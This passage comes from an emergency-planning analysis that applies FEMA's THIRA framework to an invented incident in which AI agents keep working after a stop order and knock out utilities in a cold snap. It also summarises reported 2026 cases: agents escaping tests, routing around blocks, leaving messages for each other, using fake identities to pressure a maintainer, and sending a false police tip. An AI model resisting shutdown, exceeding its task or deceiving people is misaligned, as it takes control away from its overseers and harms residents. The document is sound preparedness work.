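| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, concealment, measurable harm |
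| 5 | Controls and corrections fail and harm is large, or an AI pursuing the wrong goal sets off cascading failures in critical infrastructure |

These levels are hard to apply consistently. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an August analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, rated that summer's incidents at level 2. It also found two of the seven signs in the attack on Hugging Face, which is enough for level 3 on a literal reading. It found three in a British government test, after an agent created fake online identities to pressure a software project's maintainer. That meets one of the criteria for level 4. The institute evidently gave more weight to how isolated the incidents were, but a state official using only the table might well have picked a higher level.

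An incident in which AI agents disrupt utilities across part of one state would fit most of the wording for level 4. It would also meet one of the two criteria for level 5, because the failures cascade through critical infrastructure, even if they last three days and most of the country never notices. The scale is better at describing how an AI behaves and how common the behavior has become than how many residents need help. A planner can use it to acknowledge that the scenario is at least two levels above anything the institute has recorded, but not to estimate its impacts in numbers.

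A two-level jump needs justifying because the scenario has to stay close to what has actually happened. The agents' behavior can be fairly ordinary for 2026. When staff block one route, the agents continue by another, as OpenAI's did in early July. The consequences are larger because the victim is less well defended than Hugging Face, which uses AI to defend itself. The institute's analysts think a similar intrusion at an organization with weaker defenses could easily have done more damage.

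### The invented incident

With the severity set near the bottom of the Bounded range, the state's context description might read:

> At 6:40 a.m. on a Tuesday in January, with temperatures near 10°F, an out-of-state software company orders its AI agents to stop after they begin changing systems outside their assignment. The agents have been doing routine maintenance for an IT provider in the state's largest city. The provider runs computer systems for electric, water and telephone companies, 29 counties and 9 cities. Most of the agents stop when ordered. Others keep working from servers that neither company controls and reverse some of the provider's repairs. At 8:15 a.m. the provider disconnects its clients. Utilities that can no longer monitor parts of their networks shut those parts down to protect equipment, and counties switch to paper. The software company cannot confirm that every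 copy has stopped until 6:40 a.m. on Friday. Two neighboring states use the same provider and need the same specialists.

The cold makes each hour without power more dangerous, and the incident hits on a weekday morning as county offices open. Nobody in the scenario intends to harm the state, so the incident stays in the technological category. The software company is outside the state, so the governor can't simply order it to act, and the state must find out who can.

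Most of the damage comes through the IT provider. One provider's failure can reach dozens of organizations that have never heard of the AI company. *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update*, an analysis for Congress by Humphreys and Tang, notes that disruptions may spread further when a few suppliers provide much of the technology. The intruders behind the 2019 SolarWinds attack exploited the same weakness. According to GAO, the audit agency that works for Congress, they targeted support software that many federal agencies used rather than attacking the agencies directly.

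The scenario is least convincing where the disruption spreads from the provider's computers to the power lines. Utilities often keep the computers that control equipment separate from their office computers, and good operators can run a network by hand for a while. The scenario therefore has the utilities shut equipment down themselves. Colonial Pipeline did this in 2021, when it stopped its fuel pipeline after ransomware reached its business systems. Before writing the figure down, the planner should ask an electric utility's engineers whether it would do the same on a freezing morning.

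The company's failure to notice the problem earlier is easier to explain. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, in all of the summer's incidents some safeguards were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some way to reach the internet. A maintenance contractor could easily meet the last two conditions during ordinary business.

### Filling in the standardized impacts

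The state can now fill in the numbers in FEMA's fixed phrases. For each utility service, it estimates how many customers depend on the provider's clients and then what share of those customers would lose service.

| Standardized impact | Entry | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| (#) customers (without power service) | 400,000 | 40 percent of the 1 million customers whose electric utilities use the provider |
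| (#) customers (without water service) | 150,000 | 30 percent of 500,000 water customers |
| (#) customers (without communications service) | 500,000 | 350,000 whose home internet fails with the power, plus 150,000 others |
| (#) people affected | 1,500,000 | The three groups above, converted to people and adjusted for overlap |
| (#) jurisdictions affected | 38 | The 29 counties and 9 cities |
| (#) partner organizations involved in incident management | 120 | 38 local governments, 31 utilities and telephone companies, 18 state agencies, 12 federal bodies, 21 businesses and charities |

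A January power cut would also send people to shelters and hospitals, and some would die of cold or of fumes from generators. The state would estimate those impacts, but its winter storm or earthquake entry will almost certainly have higher figures for them, so the AI incident wouldn't change what the state plans for.

The number of people affected needs the most care, because the same household can appear in the customer counts for power, water and communications. At 2.6 people per customer, roughly the average household size, the total is between 1.3 million and 2.73 million. The low figure applies if every customer without power or water is also among the 500,000 without communications. The high figure applies if no household lost more than one service, which would mean 1,050,000 separate customers.

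The state's estimate of 1.5 million people is near the bottom of the range because most of the losses overlap. The state starts with the 400,000 customers without power, 350,000 of whom also lost internet. Another 150,000 have power but no communications. The state assumes that all but 27,000 of the 150,000 customers without water are already in one of these groups. The total is 577,000 customers, or 1.5 million people. Adding the full counts for power, communications and water would have put the estimate at 45 percent of the state's population instead of 25 percent.

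The multiplier is approximate because a customer is an account. An apartment building with 200 tenants may have one water meter, and a family of four may have four phone lines. If each communications customer were a single person with a phone, the range would be 1.04 million to 1.93 million, which would still include the 1.5 million figure.

Planners also have to agree on who counts as affected. Here it means people who lose at least one of the three services at home. If it included everyone living in a county whose offices had switched to paper, the total might be 4 million, and the incident would look nearly three times as large even though no more homes had lost power. Either definition is defensible, but the state has to write down the one it used and apply it to its other hazards.

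The state can use the total to check the severity it chose. The threshold between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion in economic damage. Stix and colleagues took the $1 billion threshold that a 2011 federal assessment used to count a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, and adjusted it for inflation. The invented incident would have to cost about $930 per person affected to reach $1.4 billion. The US economy produces roughly $250 per person per day, so even if every affected resident's share of output stopped for all three days, the loss would be only about $1.1 billion. Burst pipes, spoiled stock and replacement computers might raise the total above the threshold, but on cost alone the incident could well be a Deviation.

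Downgrading it for that reason would be a mistake. The federal assessment used a threshold of only $100 million for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, which the invented incident would easily exceed even after adjusting for inflation. Cost is also a poor guide to persistence. Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both of their measures, which they thought reasonable for their 12 scenarios, and they warn that their boundaries aren't exact. A state can judge persistence directly. People in the scenario spend three days trying to stop the agents, which fits the description of Bounded loss of control much better than a deleted database does.

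### Comparing the scale with CrowdStrike

The closest precedent for this scenario was an accident on July 19, 2024, when the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed Windows computers around the world. CISA's *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024) gives Microsoft's estimate of 8.5 million affected devices, less than one percent of all Windows machines. Airlines, banks, retailers and emergency services all had problems within hours, so the share of computers that fail is a poor measure of how much disruption follows.

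If the 8.5 million devices had been spread evenly over the world's population, a state of 6 million people would have had about 6,300 of them. An American state of that size probably had more, since rich countries have more computers and more customers for security software. An AI incident that damaged 3,000 computers in the invented state would therefore affect well under the number that one bad update has probably already affected in a real state of that size.

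The outage also makes the local government part of the scenario believable. The Center for Internet Security's *Monitoring and Support During the CrowdStrike Falcon Outage* describes state and local governments, including 911 dispatch centers, losing access to their systems and turning to manual operations. In some areas, according to the Congressional Research Service, 911 centers could still take voice calls while their computer systems were down. Counties in the scenario would face similar conditions.

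The CrowdStrike outage gives much less support to the utility figures. The Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* reports that phone networks stayed up, although some phone companies had trouble with their own business systems. FEMA's public alert system reportedly worked normally too, but some of the broadcasters that relay its messages had problems. This weakens the scenario's estimate that 150,000 customers would lose communications while they still had power. A cautious planner might lower that figure, or at least ask the telephone companies what would have to fail before calls stopped.

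The outage didn't black out large numbers of homes either. For a precedent, the planner has to look at deliberate attacks. The best-known one, in western Ukraine in December 2015, cut power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. The invented incident leaves 400,000 customers without power, nearly twice as many, though no one in it is trying to cause a blackout. That estimate is the entry a skeptical utility executive should challenge first.

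The AI incident would be harder to recover from than CrowdStrike's in one way. CrowdStrike knew what it had done and could tell everyone how to undo it, and by July 21 Microsoft had released a repair tool that technicians could carry from machine to machine on a USB drive. The work was tedious, but technicians had to repair each computer only once. In the invented state, some of the agents are still running, so a technician who restores a computer on Tuesday may have to restore it again on Wednesday.

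### Impacts with no standard field

FEMA's standardized impacts are mostly counts of people, customers, places and organizations. They have no field for duration, so a six-hour power outage affecting 400,000 customers produces the same entry as a three-day outage affecting the same number. The community can express urgency later by setting a time in a capability target, but that time describes its plans rather than the incident.

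For an earthquake this matters less. The shaking stops by itself, and planners know roughly how long it takes to fix a substation. With loss of control, the main uncertainty is when the cause will end. FEMA lets communities add impacts of their own, and three would fill the worst of the gap. To keep them close to FEMA's style, the state could word them as:

- (#) hours until operators confirm that all copies of the AI system have stopped: 72
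- (#) computer systems to rebuild before they can return to service: 3,000
- (#) agencies working with manual procedures: 60

The 72 hours run from the stop order to confirmation that nothing is still running, which may come long after the last harmful action. Confirmation requires answers from every hosting company the agents might have used, some of them abroad and most with no contract with the state. Hugging Face's timeline of an intrusion by AI agents, cited by the Institute for Security and Technology, offers a partial comparison. It lists about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or more than 160 an hour. It shows that agents can keep an intrusion going for longer than 72 hours. But the four and a half days include the time before anyone had noticed, when nobody had ordered the agents to stop, so the timeline is weak evidence of how long agents would last once a company was trying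 to shut them down.

Technicians must wipe and rebuild 3,000 computers, some of which may be healthy, because the provider can't prove which ones are safe. The scale that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues designed has a threshold above which people can't return systems to a safe state without "destructive measures", and wiping thousands of computers is a modest example of such measures. At four hours each, the rebuilds would take 12,000 hours, or 12 days for 100 technicians working ten hours a day. Power would return long before the counties recovered. The largest comparable number from a real AI incident is 15, the number of outsiders' computers that ran software an agent had published during one of Anthropic's tests. The software was available for about an hour.

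The 60 agencies belong to 38 local governments, since one county may have a sheriff's office, a dispatch center and a clerk all working on paper. The planner can check the number of agencies more easily than the other two figures, by asking each agency whether it uses the provider and what it would do without it. Some will find that their manual procedure is stored on the provider's server, so it may be unavailable when they need it.

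FEMA can't add up different states' figures for a custom impact unless those states have agreed on its wording. Made-up hazard categories have the same drawback.

### Recording how weak the numbers are

In the finished entry, an estimate of 400,000 customers looks equally precise whether it came from a century of storm records or an afternoon's discussion. The state therefore has to record where the number came from in a place the reader will find it. The simplest place is the context description, with a fuller note in the state's own files.

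That note should separate the facts the state can check from its guesses. The facts are the provider's client list, the number of customers each utility has and the number of computers the provider manages, and anyone can update them in a week. The 40 percent of customers who lose power, the 30 percent who lose water and the 72 hours are judgments, and a more accurate client list won't make them more reliable.

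The guesses also depend on one another. If the utilities kept the power on by running their networks by hand, the 400,000 power outages would fall to zero, and so would the 350,000 internet failures they caused. That would leave 150,000 customers without water and 150,000 without communications, or between 390,000 and 780,000 people, depending on the overlap. One doubtful assumption about how operators would behave therefore accounts for about half to three-quarters of the people in the scenario. A state that gave a range for each figure without mentioning that the figures vary together would mislead its readers.

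For each guessed figure, the note could give a low and a high estimate, the reason for the figure entered, the people who supplied it and the date. The low estimate for power should be zero. If possible, the planner should ask utility engineers, the IT provider and the state's own security staff separately before bringing them together, since people in a meeting tend to settle on the first number they hear. A tabletop exercise, in which officials talk through an incident hour by hour, would be a good test of the 72 hours.

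Experts have the same difficulty. Half of the 12 concrete scenarios in the Apollo Research study had no existing cost estimate, so Stix and colleagues made their own rough calculations. The planner also can't look up what other states assumed unless those states choose to share their filings.

The date on the note matters more than it would for a flood, because figures entered in 2028 will support targets for three years, and AI agents changed a great deal in the first eleven months of 2026 alone. If a real incident shows that a company can stop all its agents within an hour of trying, the state should lower the 72-hour figure. If agents survive for two weeks on other people's servers, the state will want to know which of its estimates depend on the assumption that they can't.

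## Cybersecurity, intelligence and law enforcement capabilities

After estimating impacts, the state sets capability targets in the third THIRA step. The capabilities most directly involved in stopping the runaway agents are Cybersecurity and a group that covers intelligence and law enforcement. FEMA provides standard wording for these targets, and the state mostly decides what numbers to fill in.

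### The parts of a capability target

The time limit in a capability target matters as much as the amount. The State of Oregon's *2024 State Capability Assessment* (2024), a survey for the state's agencies, counties, tribes and some cities, includes a typical target for medical care. Within 5 days of an incident, Oregon aims to sort 4,900 patients by urgency, begin treating them and move them to a suitable facility. That is an average of 980 patients a day. If the limit were 10 days, half as many doctors and ambulances might be enough.

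Oregon put "30%" next to the 4,900, which suggests that it expects about 16,300 people to need care and plans to handle fewer than a third of them. A target is a chosen goal, so it can be lower than the estimated need.

Other targets set an interval for a recurring task. Oregon, for example, aims to update some emergency plans every two years. These plans define the roles of 33 partner organizations in 45 jurisdictions. The state can meet this target without an emergency. But a target like this only shows whether people did the work on time, not whether they did it well.

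Oregon uses one scenario, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off its coast, to set both of these targets and its targets for public warnings and coordination. Adding AI loss of control to the state's list of hazards would probably not change the medical target. It could make a difference only for capabilities where an earthquake scenario gives planners little information, and Cybersecurity is the obvious candidate.

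### Cybersecurity: 240 plans out of 240

FEMA's standard Cybersecurity target is recurring. The community states how often it will review its cyber incident plans and, where appropriate, update them in light of evolving threats. It also states how many publicly managed or regulated critical infrastructure facilities, such as waterworks and power stations, the plans cover.

Suppose the invented state has 240 of these facilities and aims to review all their plans every year. By December, staff have reviewed all 240, so the state has met its target and reports no gap, even though none of the plans mentions an AI agent.

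On the Tuesday of the scenario, a water utility's plan might have staff reset the stolen password, rebuild the infected computer and call the police. Those are sensible steps for a different problem. The agents came in through the IT provider's maintenance access, which the utility had approved, not with a stolen password, and some of them are undoing repairs. A detective looking for whoever was responsible would find a software company that is trying to help.

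A state can count plans that omit AI agents without cheating, but a strict reviewer could argue that such plans no longer reflect evolving threats and refuse to count them. A state with a strict reviewer would report 0 of 240 and look far worse than a lenient neighbor with identical plans.

A plan that mentions AI may still address only its use by human attackers. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), a late-November alert, describes hackers using AI agents to automate parts of their attacks. CISA had responded to numerous such incidents, including some at state and local governments. It found that the tools make attacks faster and more numerous without changing the methods, so it recommends familiar defenses: taking systems off the public internet, installing security updates quickly, strengthening logins and limiting what each account can do. These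 defenses, especially the account limits, would also help against a runaway agent. But a plan based on the alert would assume a human attacker, who can be arrested or may give up.

FEMA lets communities add targets of their own, and a more useful one for this hazard might read:

> Within 2 hours of notice that an AI agent is acting outside its operator's control, 240 critical infrastructure facilities can cut off the agent's accounts and its supplier's remote access, and can maintain essential services without them for 72 hours.

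The 72 hours come from the scenario. The two-hour limit is a judgment, but the IT provider in the scenario took 95 minutes to disconnect its clients after the stop order, so a much shorter limit would be optimistic. The last clause is important because, if the target covered disconnection alone, the utilities in the scenario would meet it by taking the step that led to the blackout.

To test itself against this target, the state would need to run drills in which facilities actually disconnect their suppliers, preferably on a mild day. If 60 facilities could do both parts, the result would be 60 of 240. The target's weakness is that the two hours begin only when somebody notifies the facility, which may happen late. The Australian government heard nothing about the breach of its Medicare portal for about three months.

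Drills at 240 sites may be more than a state can afford. A cheaper option is to keep the yearly review and define what a plan must contain before it counts. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with CISA, the NSA and agencies in Canada, New Zealand and Britain, is a good starting point. ExecutiveGov lists the five kinds of risk it covers, and a reviewer could turn each into a question for the facility:

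- Privilege: which agents, including suppliers' agents, can reach our systems, and what can they change?
- Design and configuration: who set up those permissions, and when did anyone last check them?
- Behavior: how would we notice an agent working outside its task?
- Structure: what else stops working if we cut the agent off?
- Accountability: who can order it to stop, and does that person answer the phone at 3 a.m.?

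The agencies also advise organizations to consider whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simpler automation may carry less risk. For some facilities, the best result of the review would be a decision not to use an agent, which would leave one fewer to plan for.

### Capabilities with a terrorism limit

Four capabilities cover learning about a threat, stopping it and tracing it to its source. All four belong to Prevention, the mission area limited to terrorism. Three also belong to Protection, so a state can enter AI loss of control under those three by treating it as a Protection matter. The fourth, Forensics and Attribution, belongs only to Prevention, so it does not properly cover an incident that does not involve terrorism.

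FEMA's one-sentence definitions of the three shared capabilities are broad. Interdiction, for example, includes halting "threats and/or hazards", which could easily include an AI agent. The standard targets are narrower, and several depend on the fusion center, an office where police and analysts from different agencies pool information about threats, and the Joint Terrorism Task Force, an investigative team that the FBI leads.

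| Core capability | Standard target, in short | What transfers to AI loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and Information Sharing | Review intelligence work regularly; after a "credible threat", share information with a set number of agencies | Most of it, if the right organizations are on the list |
| Interdiction and Disruption | After a credible threat, contact the fusion center and task force, and identify staff to help act against "identified suspects and/or contraband" | The contacts and the staff |
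| Screening, Search, and Detection | After a credible threat, screen a set number of "people requiring screening" | Nothing in the target |
| Forensics and Attribution | After a "suspected terrorist attack", contact the same two bodies and identify staff to help gather evidence and find the perpetrators | Skill in handling evidence |

The Intelligence and Information Sharing target suits the hazard best because warnings are shared the same way whatever the cause, but the state needs to change who receives them. A list of 50 police departments, sheriffs and National Guard units would satisfy the target, but in the hypothetical incident the people who most need the warning work for 31 utilities and telephone companies. The state should also have contacts at CISA and the larger AI companies, since the first sign of trouble may appear on a company's computers.

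Police can also receive false information from an AI agent. In July 2026, an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia Police Department. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October. The police criticized the delay, which they put at roughly two months. One false tip is a nuisance, but several thousand in a day could hide the real ones during an incident that had already stretched the police. A fusion center could prepare by deciding in advance how it will check who sent a tip, but the standard target gives it no reason to do so.

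Whether the Interdiction and Disruption target fits an AI incident depends on the kind of incident. If a thief steals a model and uses it against hospitals, the thief is a suspect and the stolen files could reasonably count as contraband, so the target works as FEMA wrote it. In the invented incident there is no suspect, and the agents are running on rented servers whose owners have done nothing wrong. The state could still use the staff it identified, because detectives who investigate online crime know how to reach a hosting company at night and what legal papers it will want. That doesn't settle whether anyone has the authority to make the company switch off a server.

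Screening, Search, and Detection is the least useful of these capabilities. Its target suits an airport or a stadium, and no one would need to be screened in the hypothetical incident. A state that wanted to use the capability would have to write a target for searching computer networks, based on FEMA's definition, which includes locating threats through surveillance and sensors. That work fits more easily under Cybersecurity, except for finding copies of the AI system on other people's computers.

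Forensics and Attribution could apply for only a few hours. At 9 a.m. on the Tuesday, with power failing across the state for no known reason, officials might well suspect terrorism and contact the task force. Once the software company calls to explain, officials no longer suspect a terrorist attack, so the capability stops applying just as the state gets its best lead.

Investigators' existing skills would remain useful in a loss of control incident, but they would be looking for different things. They would need to know which model was running, who operated it, what its instructions were and where it went next, whereas after a bombing they look for a person. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that the agents' instructions did not include targeting Hugging Face, so knowing that OpenAI ran them explained only part of what happened. The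 rest of the explanation depended on records of what the agents had done.

Those records are easy to lose. The invented state plans to wipe and rebuild 3,000 computers, which would destroy whatever the agents left on them. If copying a disk took a technician an hour, 100 technicians would need three ten-hour days to copy all 3,000. They could copy 300 in three hours, but the best evidence might be on one of the other 2,700. The state should decide how many to copy before an incident, because county clerks without computers will not want to wait for forensic copies.

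### Access control and supply chains

Under the standard target for Access Control and Identity Verification, a community should be ready to accept credentials from a set number of partner organizations after an event so that, for example, a visiting line crew can get past a roadblock. In a loss of control, the urgent job is instead to shut out an AI system that already has valid access. Quickly accepting credentials from all 120 organizations in the scenario could make matters worse if those credentials are passwords rather than badges. FEMA's definition covers access to critical systems as well as places, so a state could add a target for canceling and reissuing logins.

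Supply Chain Integrity and Security is more relevant to AI loss of control than its name suggests. Under its target, the community meets regularly with partner organizations to discuss threats, dependencies and vulnerabilities in private supply chains. The hypothetical incident spreads through such a dependency, because one IT company serves 29 counties. If the state included IT providers in those meetings, it could learn this before the company's agents escaped control.

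### The federal guidance on AI control incidents

In mid-October 2026, the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published the first detailed US guidance on incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the current administration's term for AI. The guidance followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others reported that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations (Johnson, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, 2026).

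The intended readers are companies that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies say the practices may also apply to organizations that deploy such agents, which could include a state agency or its IT provider.

The agencies define an "SI control incident" as an incident in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on its task or the means of human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near-miss is an event that was not a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

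NIST and its partners distinguish a control incident, in which an AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, but a control incident may involve no hacking, such as when an AI agent moves machinery, contacts outsiders or makes payments without authorization.

Hoefer describes a case that seems to fit. Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it instead. In May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. The department reported that its systems were never compromised, so there was no breach for a cyber incident plan to address.

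The federal definition is useful to a state because it excludes cases where an adversary directs the agent, which supports keeping stolen models under the cyberattack entry and runaway models under a technological entry. It also gives the state an official term for the event that should prompt a company to warn it. But the definition covers more than AI loss of control. The visa model went beyond its task, and there is no sign that it resisted an order to stop. RAND's definition, from Somani and colleagues, also requires harmful consequences, and this incident had hardly any. A state that asked for reports of every control incident would receive many trivial ones, partly because "significant" has no agreed measure yet. The agencies list severity scores as future work.

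#### What the ten practices involve

The practices are ordered from preparing for an incident to reporting it. Practice 1 covers technical controls. Companies should give agents only the access their tasks need, use computers that they discard after one use, keep agents from communicating through unintended channels, and allow connections only to approved addresses. They should expect agents to find and exploit mistakes often. The agencies draw particular attention to agents copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and agents running a model where nobody is monitoring it. Companies should also write a policy for responding to particular situations, automate its enforcement, and build a way to cut agents off quickly.

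Practice 2, on people and organization, says a company should decide what counts as an incident and how severe it is, run drills, bring in independent outside auditors, and open a channel through which outsiders can report what its agents are doing to them. For a state, that channel may be the most valuable item in the document, because without it a county official who traces strange activity to an AI company has to call the company's main switchboard.

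Practices 3 and 4 concern monitoring and whether a company can trust its monitors. Companies should look for ways agents could persist on a system or leave messages for one another, as OpenAI's agents did in July. They should also avoid relying on AI systems alone to watch other AI systems. But Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that the leading companies rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring, because there is too much data for people to read.

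Practice 5, on evidence, includes reconstructing what the agents did, keeping tamper-resistant logs, and finding the root cause. Practice 6 is to contain and shut down the activity. Under practice 7, companies verify and strengthen their containment before letting agents run again. The agencies want executives to be briefed on the risks and then be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project.

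The last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information with the public. The government channels go to NIST, the NSA and CISA, and accept reports of near-misses as well as incidents. A governor would have to hear about them from one of those agencies, the company or the press.

#### How the practices match FEMA's capabilities

The agencies tie their practices to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing cyber risk, rather than to FEMA's list of core capabilities. The matches below are therefore an analyst's interpretation.

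| Practice | Closest core capability | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Cybersecurity; Access Control and Identity Verification | Well, except for controls on copying a model |
| 2. Organizational readiness | Planning; Operational Coordination | Well |
| 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity | Cybersecurity | Well on the state's own networks |
| 4. Validating and securing monitors | None | No capability covers checking AI that watches other AI |
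| 5. Evidence | Forensics and Attribution | In substance, but that capability is for terrorism |
| 6. Mitigation and shutdown | None in practice | Interdiction and Disruption fits by definition, but its target requires suspects or contraband |
| 7. Containment before restarting | Cybersecurity | Partly, since it covers restoring computers but not approving an AI system's return |
| 8. Coordination with affected parties | Operational Coordination | Well |
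| 9. Notifying government | Intelligence and Information Sharing | Well, although the reports go to federal agencies |
| 10. Informing the public | Public Information and Warning | Partly, since residents need instructions more than an account of the failure |

A state may be unable to carry out a practice even if it fits well in the table. Practices 1 to 7 mostly take place inside a company's own systems, where a state has no staff and usually no access. The state has more influence as a customer. Its contracts could require IT providers to follow the practices and to send the state the same notice they send to the federal government. In the invented incident, these terms would cover the provider, which could demand the same of the software company. The state could record those contracts as progress under Supply Chain Integrity and Security.

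Hoefer points out that the more candid a report of this kind is about what failed and what engineers knew, the more useful it is both to other companies and to anyone who wants to sue. A company following voluntary guidance may therefore decide to write less.

#### Mandatory reports of cyber incidents

A separate federal rule under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require covered organizations to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). CISA missed Congress's October 4, 2025 deadline for the final rule, which reached the White House budget office for review on October 2, 2026 (Chemical Facility Security News' *CISA Sends CIRCIA Reporting Final Rule to OMB* (2026)).

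The rule would probably cover the hypothetical incident, because the utilities are critical infrastructure and something interfered with their computers. It would be less useful for early warning. A utility that realized at 8:15 a.m. on Tuesday that it had a reportable incident would have until 8:15 a.m. on Friday to report it, which is 95 minutes after the software company confirms that every copy has stopped. The rule also concerns cyber incidents, so if an agent caused harm without breaching a computer system, the harm might never be reported.

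### The National Cyber Incident Response Plan

The 2016 National Cyber Incident Response Plan sets out how the federal government coordinates its response to a major cyberattack. CISA released a draft update in December 2024 and took comments until February 14, 2025. *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, a Newsweek article by Matthews based on interviews with former White House and FBI officials, still describes the update as a draft. A state writing targets now should treat the 2016 plan as the official one and check whether the update is final before its next THIRA.

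Under the draft, a Cyber Unified Coordination Group would coordinate federal work during a major incident. The FBI would lead efforts to investigate and counter the threat, CISA would give technical help to the affected organizations, and intelligence officials would gather and analyze information. CISA's role would be the same in a loss of control, since a utility with damaged computers needs the same help whether a person or an AI damaged them. The FBI could secure evidence and question the company responsible for the AI, but the rest of its role is less clear because it would have no hostile group to disrupt and perhaps no crime to charge.

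The draft includes a severity scale with six levels. The last column below shows how an official might apply it to the invented incident.

| Level | Meaning | Invented incident |
|---|---|---|
| 0, white | Unconfirmed or insignificant | 6:40 a.m. Tuesday: the company orders its agents to stop, and nobody in the state knows |
| 1, green | Unlikely to have wider consequences | Passed over |
| 2, yellow | Could have wider consequences | 8:15 a.m.: the provider disconnects its clients |
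| 3, orange | Measurable impact expected on public safety, national security or the economy | Utilities begin shutting down equipment |
| 4, red | Severe, with significant consequences expected | 400,000 customers are without power near 10°F |
| 5, black | Imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives | Arguable, because the cold could kill people |

Officials would move up this scale quickly, perhaps within a morning. A state could plan for that, for instance by having its emergency operations center open at level 2 instead of waiting for the blackout.

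The scale works less well for lowering a rating, because its levels depend on consequences and not on whether anyone can stop the cause. Suppose the utilities restore power on Wednesday night by running their networks by hand. An official could reasonably lower the rating to 2 while the agents were still running and no one knew when they would stop. Local officials who saw the lower rating might then reconnect to the provider. The Institute for Security and Technology's warning levels have the opposite bias, since they rise with an AI system's behavior even when few residents notice anything. During an incident, the state would do better to report both how many people are without services and whether the operator has confirmed that the system has stopped.

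Federal officials know that the existing documents need work. The administration's AI Action Plan, quoted in Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026), calls for adding AI incident response to "existing incident response doctrine" in the public and private sectors. Raunak and Cihon presented *AI Incident Management* at a NIST workshop in May that drew more than 400 participants. The resulting report, which NIST announced on November 2 (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026), lists the remaining work, including revising NIST's general guidelines on cyber incidents and clarifying the responsibilities of AI developers, deployers and users.

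## Public information, coordination and continuity

While the software company tries to stop its agents, the state has to warn residents, run the response and keep its own offices working. FEMA's *2019 THIRA/SPR Target Reporting Requirements Matrix* gives standard targets for most of this work. They fit an AI incident better than the law enforcement targets do, because they don't mention suspects or terrorism. But continuity, the planning that keeps an organization's most important work going when its usual systems fail, isn't one of the 32 capabilities and has no standard target.

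### Reaching residents

The target for Public Information and Warning states how quickly the community aims to deliver "reliable and actionable information" to everyone the incident affects, and how many people that is. It also states how many of them have access and functional needs (a deaf resident, for example, may not hear a siren) and how many have limited English. The State of Oregon aims to reach 2,548,000 people within 6 hours of an earthquake, including 290,000 with access and functional needs and 66,400 with limited English. In the same proportions, the 1.5 million people affected in the invented state would include about 171,000 with access and functional needs and 39,000 with limited English.

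The state's earthquake would probably affect more than 1.5 million people, and the AI incident is unlikely to raise that number. But it would make messages harder to deliver and harder for residents to trust.

On the Tuesday of the scenario, 400,000 customers have no power for a television or an internet router. Many will rely on their phones until the batteries run down, and then on car radios. In the latest national test, on November 17, 2026, FEMA and the Federal Communications Commission tested the Emergency Alert System, which reaches people through television and radio. *FEMA Addresses Rumors Ahead Of Today's Emergency Alert Test* (James, 2026) reports that they left out Wireless Emergency Alerts, which go to phones and were last part of a nationwide test in 2023. Planners therefore have no recent national result for phone alerts, which most people in a blackout would look at first.

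If a county's emergency manager sends local alerts from a computer that the IT provider runs, staff may be unable to log in to the alert system even if the system itself is working. Each of the 29 client counties could arrange for the state or a neighboring county to send alerts on its behalf, and test the arrangement on an ordinary day.

### Forged messages

The target measures only what the state sends. The state could reach all 1.5 million people on time while the same people also received five forged notices, one saying that the tap water was safe again. AI makes such notices easy to write in any style or language, and an agent trying to avoid being shut off might have a reason to send them. There is little evidence so far that agents have this motive. The closest cases from 2026 are the agent that invented online identities to pressure a software project and the one that sent a false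 tip to the Philadelphia police. In the scenario, ordinary criminals exploiting the confusion are at least as likely as the agent to forge notices.

Forged conversations could be harder to counter than forged notices. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 6,923 people held text conversations, some with AI systems and some with human persuaders. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the policy issues and had each prepared for about eight paid hours. The AI still shifted people's opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, it was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate to a charity.

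The AI's advantage over debaters seems to come from the volume of text it produces. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly a debater's speed and length, it did no better than the debaters. Longer replies gave the AI room for more factual claims, and the total number of claims predicted opinion change better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing when their partner was making things up.

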